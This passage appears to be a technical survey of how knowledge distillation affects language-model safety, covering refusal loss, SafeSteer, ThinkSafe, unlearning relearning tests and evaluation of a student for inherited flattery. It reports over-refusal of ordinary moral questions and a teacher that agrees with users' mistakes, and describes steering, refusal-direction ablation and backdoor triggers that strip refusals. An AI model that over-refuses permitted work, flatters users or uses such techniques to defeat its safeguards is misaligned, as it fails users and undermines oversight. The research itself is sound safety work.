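Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured this loss in chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The students had 2 to 3 billion parameters and the teachers 7 to 9 billion. They trained the students on about 11,400 everyday instructions, giving equal weight to matching the reference answers and matching the teacher's probabilities.

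The researchers also varied the prompt template, the fixed text around each request. A chat template uses special tokens to mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. The plain template only labels the instruction and the response. Every student in the table answered the test questions in its chat template, as a deployed chatbot would. SORRY-Bench, like HarmBench, is a set of harmful requests. The quality score measures how much a student's answers to ordinary requests overlap with reference answers.

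| Student | Distillation | Complies, SORRY-Bench | Complies, HarmBench | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | None | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| Llama 3B | Plain format | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| Llama 3B | Chat format | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2B | Plain format | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| Gemma 2B | Chat format | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
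| Qwen 3B | None | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
| Qwen 3B | Plain format | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| Qwen 3B | Chat format | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

Distillation in the chat format made every student more compliant with harmful requests. The plain format increased compliance much less, but it also improved ordinary answers less. The 29.8% for Llama may be an outlier, since the same student scored 12.6% after plain-format distillation with the reverse KL.

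Much of the damage doesn't depend on the teacher. When the researchers fine-tuned the students without a teacher, on the same data in the chat format, compliance on SORRY-Bench reached 28.7% for Llama, 53.2% for Gemma and 41.7% for Qwen, close to the figures for distillation. Only Llama's HarmBench result was much worse with a teacher, at 39.8% compared with 22.5% without one.

Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different templates, and concluded that the student's template matters most. The combination of templates seems to matter more, because compliance rose by just 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points when only the student used the chat template, and the large increases appeared when both models used it.

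They recommend distilling in the plain format and deploying in the chat format. This protects refusals only when requests use the chat format. On plain-format requests, students distilled in that format complied with 41% to 58% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 20% to 45% before distillation. Anyone running published weights can choose the format, so the recommendation suits a developer who controls how requests reach the model.

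Other work has found similar losses. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that simple distillation for reasoning systematically weakens safety. According to *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), even repeatedly distilling a model into itself on harmless tasks can have this effect. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to try to make students more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The students became less safe, although only 3.1% of jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini itself.

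### What happened to the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each student before and after distillation, using its mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine between the two directions measures how far the direction turned. The separation is the distance along the direction between the harmful and harmless means.

| Student | Cosine with original, plain | Cosine with original, chat | Separation before | Separation, plain | Separation, chat |
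|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.97 | 0.75 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.99 | 0.53 | 368.8 | 355.8 | 175.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 0.54 | 118.5 | 110.7 | 83.2 |

The format that damaged refusals more also changed the representation more. Part of that change may have little to do with refusal. The harmless prompts came from the same collection as the distillation data, so training could have shifted the activations for harmless prompts without shifting those for harmful ones.

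The measurements are also a poor substitute for testing behaviour. Llama's compliance on HarmBench more than tripled after chat-format distillation, while its separation fell by only 9%.

A small experiment on 40 harmful requests suggests that the directions still affect refusal. Ablating the direction in the chat-distilled students raised compliance from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen, so these students still had a working refusal mechanism. Llama's compliance fell, but mainly because many of its answers became incoherent. Adding the original direction to the plain-distilled students lowered compliance in all three. The researchers did not try this on the chat-distilled students, which had lost more.

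### Safety on three routes to a reasoning model

Distillation can affect other safety behaviours differently from refusal. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Developers had made the reasoning models by distillation from a stronger model, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, or reinforcement learning. The table gives averages for each method.

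| Measure | Chat models | Distillation | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% | 41.9% | 31.4% |
| Toxicity, told to avoid it | 13.5% | 13.8% | 40.9% | 20.9% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Refusal of ordinary moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% | 82.7% | 15.8% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 59.1% | 52.5% | 25.7% | 53.3% |
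| Abstention on events after training | 24.5% | 8.2% | 77.4% | 16.7% |

The distilled models kept toxicity close to the baseline and protected private data better. Given three examples that encouraged leaks, they leaked personal details in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the chat models. But they gave more stereotyped answers and more often answered questions about events they could not know about.

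The distilled models refused about a third of ordinary moral questions, yet their safety score on a set of adversarial harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%. A developer who counted refusals without checking what the models refused could wrongly conclude that they had become more cautious.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation. Kini and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1-Distill models as examples of distillation, but DeepSeek made them by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples from a larger model (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025). The difference between the first two routes may therefore come from their data. DeepSeek also built the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version from a maths model, so some gaps between these students and general chat models may reflect safety training the students never had. *Deliberative Alignment is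 Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied students that learn from a teacher to reason about safety rules, and attributed part of their unsafe behaviour to their base models.

Kini and colleagues suggest using KL divergence from the chat model as a warning sign, but it gives limited guidance on what has changed. On neutral toxicity prompts, the divergence was 357 for a distilled model and 346 for one trained by reinforcement learning, although toxicity rose much less in the distilled model.

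### Why refusal is a harder target in reasoning models

A chat model without a chain of thought has to start either refusing or answering in its first few words, but a reasoning model's decision to refuse or answer can form anywhere in its chain of thought.

Yamaguchi and colleagues had four reasoning models write several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then several answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain were far more consistent about whether to refuse than answers from different chains for the same prompt.

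In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. On one request about identity theft, the model always refused when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking for this, and almost always complied when it began by trying to work out how a person might do it. The same openings had similar effects in a Qwen student of the same teacher, so both students may have inherited the association. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test the teacher, and they had selected prompts on which the chain of thought made a large difference.

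A direction in the activations captures only part of refusal behaviour. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Under steering, the model complied with 39% of the requests when they kept its original chain of thought, 70% when they deleted it, and 94% when the model wrote a new one. It still complied with 48% when they turned steering off but kept the new chain. At least in this one model, the decision to refuse or comply depended partly on the text and partly on the activations.

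Results for other models also vary. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction made all four of their models more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and the ablation typically lowered reasoning scores by 5% to 30%. In one of the four, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that a direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals. A direction averaged over the chain of thought removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

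Matching or protecting one direction may not be enough to preserve a reasoning student's refusals, because the student also has to keep the reasoning that leads to them.

### SafeSteer

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses an internal direction to strengthen refusals in ordinary chat models. The teacher and student are copies of the same model, but the teacher runs with a refusal steering vector applied at one layer and every token. The vector is computed from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. Using one direction is reasonable here because Joad and colleagues found that directions for safety-related refusals cluster together, apart from the directions for refusing requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

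The steered teacher refused 97% to 100% of 805 harmless requests, including one about how to clean a showerhead. A student that copied all its behaviour would also refuse harmless requests, so SafeSteer has two ways of limiting what the student learns.

First, SafeSteer selects a set $S$ of 50 safety tokens. The steered teacher writes eight refusals to each harmless instruction. At each of the first five to seven positions, SafeSteer compares each token's probability in the steered and original models. The 200 tokens with the largest relative increase each receive a vote, and the 50 with the most votes form $S$. The set consists of words such as "Sorry" when only the first position is used, but with seven positions it includes words that give reasons for refusing, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

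Second, the student trains only on its own answers to 100 harmful requests, with a reverse KL loss restricted to those tokens:

$$L=\sum_{v\in S}q_v\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}.$$

Here $q_v$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $p_v$ is the steered teacher's. An invented example with three possible next words shows the effect of the restriction.

| Next word | Student | Steered teacher | Gradient, full vocabulary | Gradient, "Sorry" only |
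|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.05 | +0.60 | +0.06 |
| Here | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.24 | +0.03 |

Both losses raise the student's probability for "Sorry", whose gradient is negative, but the full loss also trains the student to prefer "Here" to "Sure", a preference unrelated to safety. The restricted loss lowers the probabilities of both "Here" and "Sure". It is smallest when the student's probability for "Sorry" is 0.29, which is $1/e$ of the teacher's, so it does not train the student to refuse as strongly as the teacher does.

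After training, the students refused 1.2% to 4.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before. The rate probably stayed low mainly because they trained only on harmful prompts, so the teacher's refusals of harmless ones influenced only the choice of tokens. Li and colleagues did not report how often a student trained on the full vocabulary refused harmless requests, which would show how much restricting the tokens adds. The restriction did help preserve maths and coding skills, where Llama-3.2-3B averaged 44.9 with it and 41.1 without it.

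Choosing the wrong tokens can severely weaken a model's refusals. When the unsteered Llama-3-8B wrote the answers used for selection, the selected tokens were mostly formatting, such as paragraph breaks. Training on them raised compliance on one jailbreak test from 1% to 75%.

### ThinkSafe

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, restore refusals in reasoning models without using an internal direction. Before each harmful request, they add an instruction telling a frozen copy of the student that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The copy then writes its own reasoning and refusal, and it answers harmless requests normally. A separate safety classifier discards unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest without the added instruction.

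The case for self-written data is that it changes the student less. Let $p$ be the original student's distribution over answers to a request, $\alpha$ the probability that one of its answers passes the classifier, and $p^+$ the distribution over its answers that pass. For any source of safe answers $r$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

If 80% of the student's answers pass, the first term is 0.22, whatever the source of the data. The second term is zero only if the data follow the student's own distribution of safe answers. On harmful requests, the added instruction distorts that distribution, so the guarantee of minimal change applies only to harmless requests.

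The instruction is still essential. Lee and colleagues tried sampling five answers without it and keeping a request only if all five were safe, but this did not make Qwen3-8B safer. A request that the model handles safely half the time has a 3% chance of being kept, so the data mostly cover cases the model already gets right.

Keeping the written reasoning in the refusals also helped in most cases. Removing it made R1-Distill-Llama-8B less safe and lowered its average reasoning score from 67.6% to 64.1%. This fits the evidence that reasoning models keep part of their refusal behaviour in the chain of thought. Without the reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model instead became slightly safer but worse at solving problems.

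### Safety, over-refusal and capability compared

Each cell gives the values before and after training. SafeSteer's figures are averages over seven harmful-request tests and five capability tests, and ThinkSafe's are averages over three and four.

| Method | Model | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSteer | Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 2.2% → 4.0% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
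| SafeSteer | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 1.4% → 2.7% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| SafeSteer | Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 2.1% → 2.2% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| SafeSteer | Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 1.6% → 1.2% | 63.6 → 63.2 |
| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6% → 37.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-4B | 29.8% → 5.8% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-8B | 26.0% → 5.6% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1 → 78.4 |
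| ThinkSafe | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.0% → 24.9% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7 → 67.6 |

The methods can't be ranked from these rows because the models and tests differ. ThinkSafe was tested for over-refusal on XSTest, which is a harder test because its harmless requests resemble harmful ones. SafeSteer's harmless requests came from a general set of instructions, so its effect on borderline requests is unknown. SafeSteer's capability results also depend on how tokens are chosen. They were measured by always taking the most likely token, and with random sampling Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 60.1 to 55.6.

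SafeSteer is effective given that it uses only 100 training prompts, but mainly in the Qwen models. On Llama-3-8B, an older preference-training method that used far more data reduced harmful compliance to 2.5%, with nearly the same capability score as SafeSteer.

It is also unclear how much the internal direction contributes to SafeSteer's results. Li and colleagues compared the steered teacher with one given a general instruction to be safe. On Qwen2.5-7B, the steered teacher complied with none of the harmful requests and the prompted teacher with 4.5%. But they did not report training a student from the prompted teacher, and their instruction was much vaguer than ThinkSafe's explicit instruction to refuse.

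Focusing the loss on safety doesn't require access to the teacher's activations, as two methods with prompted teachers show. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses no internal direction but reports better average safety and reasoning than ThinkSafe. *EOPSA* (2026) trains selectively because the prompt changes the teacher's style as well as its safety.

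However, on-policy training can take much longer. For Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues' on-policy version took 37.2 hours, compared with about 3 for ThinkSafe, and gave similar safety with slightly better reasoning.

Both SafeSteer and ThinkSafe need a student that can still refuse when steered or told to. ThinkSafe partly restored safety in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a student that had already learned to reason from a stronger teacher. Neither paper tests its method during that kind of distillation, when training on the teacher's harmless answers would keep weakening the student's tendency to refuse.

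## Checking what was dropped and what was kept

Each meaning of "dropped" needs its own evidence. Behaviour tests can show that a student does not display a behaviour, relearning tests can show that brief fine-tuning does not recover it, and internal checks can show that no known representation of it remains. The developer runs behaviour tests first because they need only prompts, and a student that still displays the behaviour needs more work before the other tests are worth running. The developer then checks the behaviours the student was supposed to keep. It helps to write down the acceptable results before training, because almost any large set of results includes some that look encouraging.

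### Comparison models

The selected student's scores mean little without other models to compare them with.

| Comparison model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The student before distillation | Did it already have the behaviour? |
| A student of a clean teacher | How common is the behaviour after the same training without it? |
| An ordinarily distilled student of the same teacher | How much would the student have inherited without selection? |
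| A student trained from scratch on filtered data | How quickly does a model that never had the behaviour learn it? |

The last of these takes the most compute, and many developers will have to do without it. The ordinarily distilled student is essential because it also checks the test. If that student does not show the behaviour, either the behaviour doesn't transfer or the test can't detect it. In both cases, failing to find the behaviour in the selected student is no evidence that the selection worked.

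If $b$ is how often each model shows the behaviour, the share of the inheritance that the selection removed is

$$\frac{b_{\text{ordinary}}-b_{\text{selected}}}{b_{\text{ordinary}}-b_{\text{clean}}}.$$

In Tang and Yen's experiments, masking divergence tokens raised the harm avoidance of Granite's harm-accepting version from 28.1% to 36.8%, compared with 44.7% for the unmodified teacher's student. Masking therefore removed about half of the inherited effect for Granite, but only 5% for the Qwen student.

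### Varying the prompts

Small changes to a prompt can bring out behaviour that a standard test misses. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that rewording questions, or putting five examples before them, could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold.

The subject of a prompt can matter as much as its form. In their work on conditional misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions and was as accurate as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. One of the eight questions came from a user bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

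A developer should therefore ask each test question in several ways: plainly, reworded, after a few examples, and in settings that resemble the distillation data. The developer should also vary the system prompt, since a preference inherited through number sequences can almost disappear under a different prompt.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a student shows a behaviour on a fraction $p$ of prompts. The probability of seeing no cases in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 0.05, so

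$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

| Rate to rule out | Prompts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Three hundred clean answers are thus compatible with a failure rate of just under 1%, or nearly 10,000 failures in a million requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how quickly a clean result becomes less informative as the behaviour gets rarer. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to decide between the two lower rates.

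When testing for triggered behaviour, the choice of prompts matters far more than their number. In the backdoor experiment described earlier, the smallest Qwen student refused 19% of the time when the prompt contained the most effective trigger. Fifteen prompts with that trigger would probably expose such a backdoor. If only one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, the developer would need about 158,000 ordinary prompts to have the same chance of finding it.

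The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the prompts represent real use. With 300 answers to one question, it bounds the failure rate only for that question. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI companies count trials in different ways when they report zero or near-zero failures. OpenAI's figure counted repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. A 0% reported without counts may even have been rounded down.

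If the developer can read the student's probabilities, each prompt gives more information than a single sampled answer would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones. With 1,000 prompts, it forecasts the worst case among 100,000. The forecasts depend on the test set, though, so they can't account for a trigger that no test prompt resembles.

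Many behaviours also have a baseline rate above zero, so the developer has to compare two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% in the selected student and 10% in the clean teacher's student, the developer needs about 3,800 prompts for each model. More prompts do not reduce the variation between training runs, so the developer should also train each kind of student with several random seeds.

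### Relearning tests

A sound relearning test has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the selected student and the comparison models on the same examples of the behaviour.
2. Repeat this at several learning rates.
3. Every few steps, measure both the behaviour and the model's general ability.
4. At each of these points, report the learning rate that recovered the most, and compare the resulting curves.

Lee and colleagues followed this pattern when they tested UNDO, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and a measurement every five steps.

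Results from a single learning rate can be badly misleading. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to make a small Llama model unlearn facts about invented authors, then fine-tuned it for one pass on those facts mixed with material it was meant to keep. In the table, recall measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the removed material the model can reproduce.

| Learning rate | Recall, unlearned model | Recall, model never taught the facts | General ability, unlearned model |
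|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.581 |
| 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.584 |
| 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.068 | 0.587 |
| 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.103 | 0.592 |
| 0.00005 | 0.358 | 0.135 | 0.550 |
| 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.109 | 0.445 |

At intermediate rates, most of the knowledge came back. At the lowest and highest rates, the unlearned model looks almost as if it had never learned the facts, but the lowest rate barely changed the model and the highest damaged it. The test therefore also has to track general ability, to detect that damage.

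The choice of optimiser and fine-tuning data mattered just as much. At a learning rate of 0.0001, recall was 0.134 with AdamW, 0.035 with plain gradient descent and 0.597 with Adagrad. At 0.00001, fine-tuning on the removed facts alone recovered nothing, while mixing them with the other material gave the 0.461 in the table. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses one fixed learning rate, so it claims only to rank models, not to measure how robust any of them is.

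A stronger attack isn't always a better test. After five passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, recall in Chen and colleagues' experiment was 0.936 for the unlearned model and 0.126 for the model never taught the facts. After ten passes it was 0.999 and 0.365. The gap narrowed because the model never taught the facts was learning them from scratch. Kaur notes more generally that a test's value depends on how much its results would differ between the two hypotheses. If fine-tuning produced the behaviour in 90% of students that had retained it without showing it and 90% of students that never had it, the result would be no evidence either way.

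Factual knowledge can be tested without teaching the answers again by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had models unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained them on four fifths of the facts and tested them on the rest. Since knowing one date doesn't help with another, any recovery had to come from knowledge still in the weights. The models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses the same split and smooths each accuracy curve before taking its maximum, so that one unusually high measurement doesn't determine the result.

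This design is harder to apply to traits, because a model trained to flatter users about their essays will probably flatter them about their code too, whether or not it had the trait before. So the comparison with a clean teacher's student is still necessary. Deeb and Roger also found signs that knowledge added by fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so a developer who tests a selection method on a planted behaviour may overestimate how well it works.

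### Looking inside the student

To check the student's internals, the developer recomputes the unwanted direction in the student, using the contrasting prompts that found it in the teacher, and trains a new probe. The developer does the same for the comparison models. If the developer finds a direction, adding and ablating it tests whether the student uses it. Steering can produce a trait even in a clean model, so the developer compares how much steering it takes and looks for whether the selected student needs less than a clean model does.

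Failing to find a direction is much weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although jailbreaks still extract the hazardous knowledge. The weights can hold information that does not appear in the activations on the test prompts, which are all a probe has to work with. Likewise, a backdoor's direction may not appear in the activations until the prompt contains the trigger.

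The search can also fail because distillation has rearranged the mechanism. Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on number series, looking in the student for each part of the teacher's circuit. The table shows how much performance fell when they ablated the main attention head for each function.

| Job of the attention head | Loss in the teacher | Loss in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting similar items in the series | 28% | No such head found |
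| Detecting numerals | 33% | 88% |
| Moving numerals to the last token | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the next number | 35% | 78% |

The three surviving heads moved from layers 4, 7 and 9 in the teacher to layers 2, 3 and 4 in the student. The student also merged two of the teacher's MLPs and dropped a third. Dropping the third was an improvement, because it pushes GPT-2 towards repeating the last number. A developer who looked for each of the teacher's components in its original layer would report that much of the mechanism was missing, even though the student can still continue the series.

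Finding a similar component is not conclusive either. The last MLPs in BERT and its student DistilBERT had very similar activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, but ablating them reduced the teacher's performance by 77% and the student's by 5%. Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score that accounts for both similarity and importance, but it averages over all matched components. If 95 of 100 pairs are identical and unimportant, and the other five matter only in the teacher, the score is still 0.95. This may be why DistilGPT-2 got an alignment score of 0.92 on the name-picking task, which it usually fails.

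Their results also suggest that an edit that is harmless in a teacher could harm its student. On the number task, the 4-billion-parameter Llama student favoured the right answer slightly more strongly than its teacher did. But ablating any one of eight components reduced the student's performance by at least 20%, while only two components in the teacher had that effect. Haskins and Adams suspect that students are also more fragile on unusual inputs, but their experiments tested only ablation.

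### Checking what the student kept

A student can match its teacher's main score and still lose the abilities that made the score trustworthy. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that distillation research routinely overlooks this and lists nine kinds of "off-metric" loss. For an ability $c$, the loss is

$$\Delta_c=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_c}\big[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\phi_c(S,x)\big)\big].$$

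Here $\phi_c$ is something we can measure in both the teacher $T$ and the student $S$, such as confidence in an answer. The function $d_c$ measures how much $\phi_c$ differs between the two models, and $D_c$ is a set of inputs on which the ability matters.

Equal accuracy can hide such a loss. In an invented example, a teacher and a student each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a person reviews any answer with confidence below 60%. The teacher's confidence is below 60% on 80 of its 100 wrong answers, while the student's is below 60% on only 20. As a result, 80 of the student's errors go unreviewed, compared with 20 of the teacher's.

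Wang cites a case in which distilled code models lost up to 285% more performance than their teachers under adversarial attack. A direct comparison of student and teacher behaviour found discrepancies of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy. The checks below adapt some of the paper's suggestions.

| Behaviour to keep | Usual score | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Solving maths problems | Correct answers | Problems at the edge of the teacher's ability, and recovery from the student's own mistakes |
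| Refusing dangerous requests | Harmful requests refused | Borderline requests, both harmful and harmless, in several languages |
| Recognising uncertainty | Correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers, and questions with missing information |
| Answering from documents | Correct answers | Whether the cited passage supports the answer, and documents that do not contain it |

Selection is meant to make the student differ from the teacher in some ways, so not every difference is a loss. Comparing the selected student with the clean teacher's student helps explain the unintended differences. If both have the same weakness, ordinary distillation is the more likely cause, and changing the selection method won't help.

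Wang recommends publishing the results as a short "Distillation Loss Statement" that covers the intended use, the abilities that matter for it, the losses found, any losses nobody measured, and why the remaining losses are acceptable. The statement sets no universal thresholds, because a loss that is harmless in one product may be dangerous in another.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer distils a maths tutor from a teacher model that tends to agree with users' mistakes, and blocks the flattery direction during training. The figures in this table are invented. The percentages come from 1,000 prompts per model, with margins of error of about 3 percentage points or less. The last row covers only wrong answers, so its margins are larger, up to 6 points. The developer could not afford to train a model on filtered data.

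| Test | Before distillation | Clean teacher | Ordinary distillation | Selected student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a mistake, ordinary prompts | 4% | 5% | 31% | 5% |
| Agrees with a mistake, prompts like the training data | 5% | 6% | 38% | 14% |
| Agrees with a mistake, after relearning (worst case) | 34% | 33% | 72% | 58% |
| Reading along the recomputed flattery direction | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
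| Maths problems solved | 52% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Wrong answers given with over 90% confidence | 30% | 32% | 33% | 51% |

On ordinary prompts, the selected student is no more flattering than the clean teacher's student. On prompts like the training data, the block removed 75% of the inherited flattery, and the remaining 8-point gap is too large to be chance. Fine-tuning also brings flattery back much more readily than in the clean teacher's student. The 25-point gap after relearning could be an underestimate, since the clean teacher's student may have learned some flattery in pretraining. The low reading along the flattery direction does not outweigh this evidence, because the student may have stored the trait elsewhere.

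The selected student kept the maths skills. It refuses fewer harmful requests than it did before distillation, but so does the clean teacher's student, so the block probably didn't cause this. The block may have caused the overconfidence, which appears only in the selected student and would be a serious fault in a tutor.

The developer can claim that the student model rarely flatters users on ordinary prompts, but not that it has lost the tendency to. The developer should not publish the weights on that basis. Even a hosted version is not ready, because pupils' questions will look a lot like the training data. The model needs another round of training to deal with the remaining flattery, the overconfidence and the weakened refusals.
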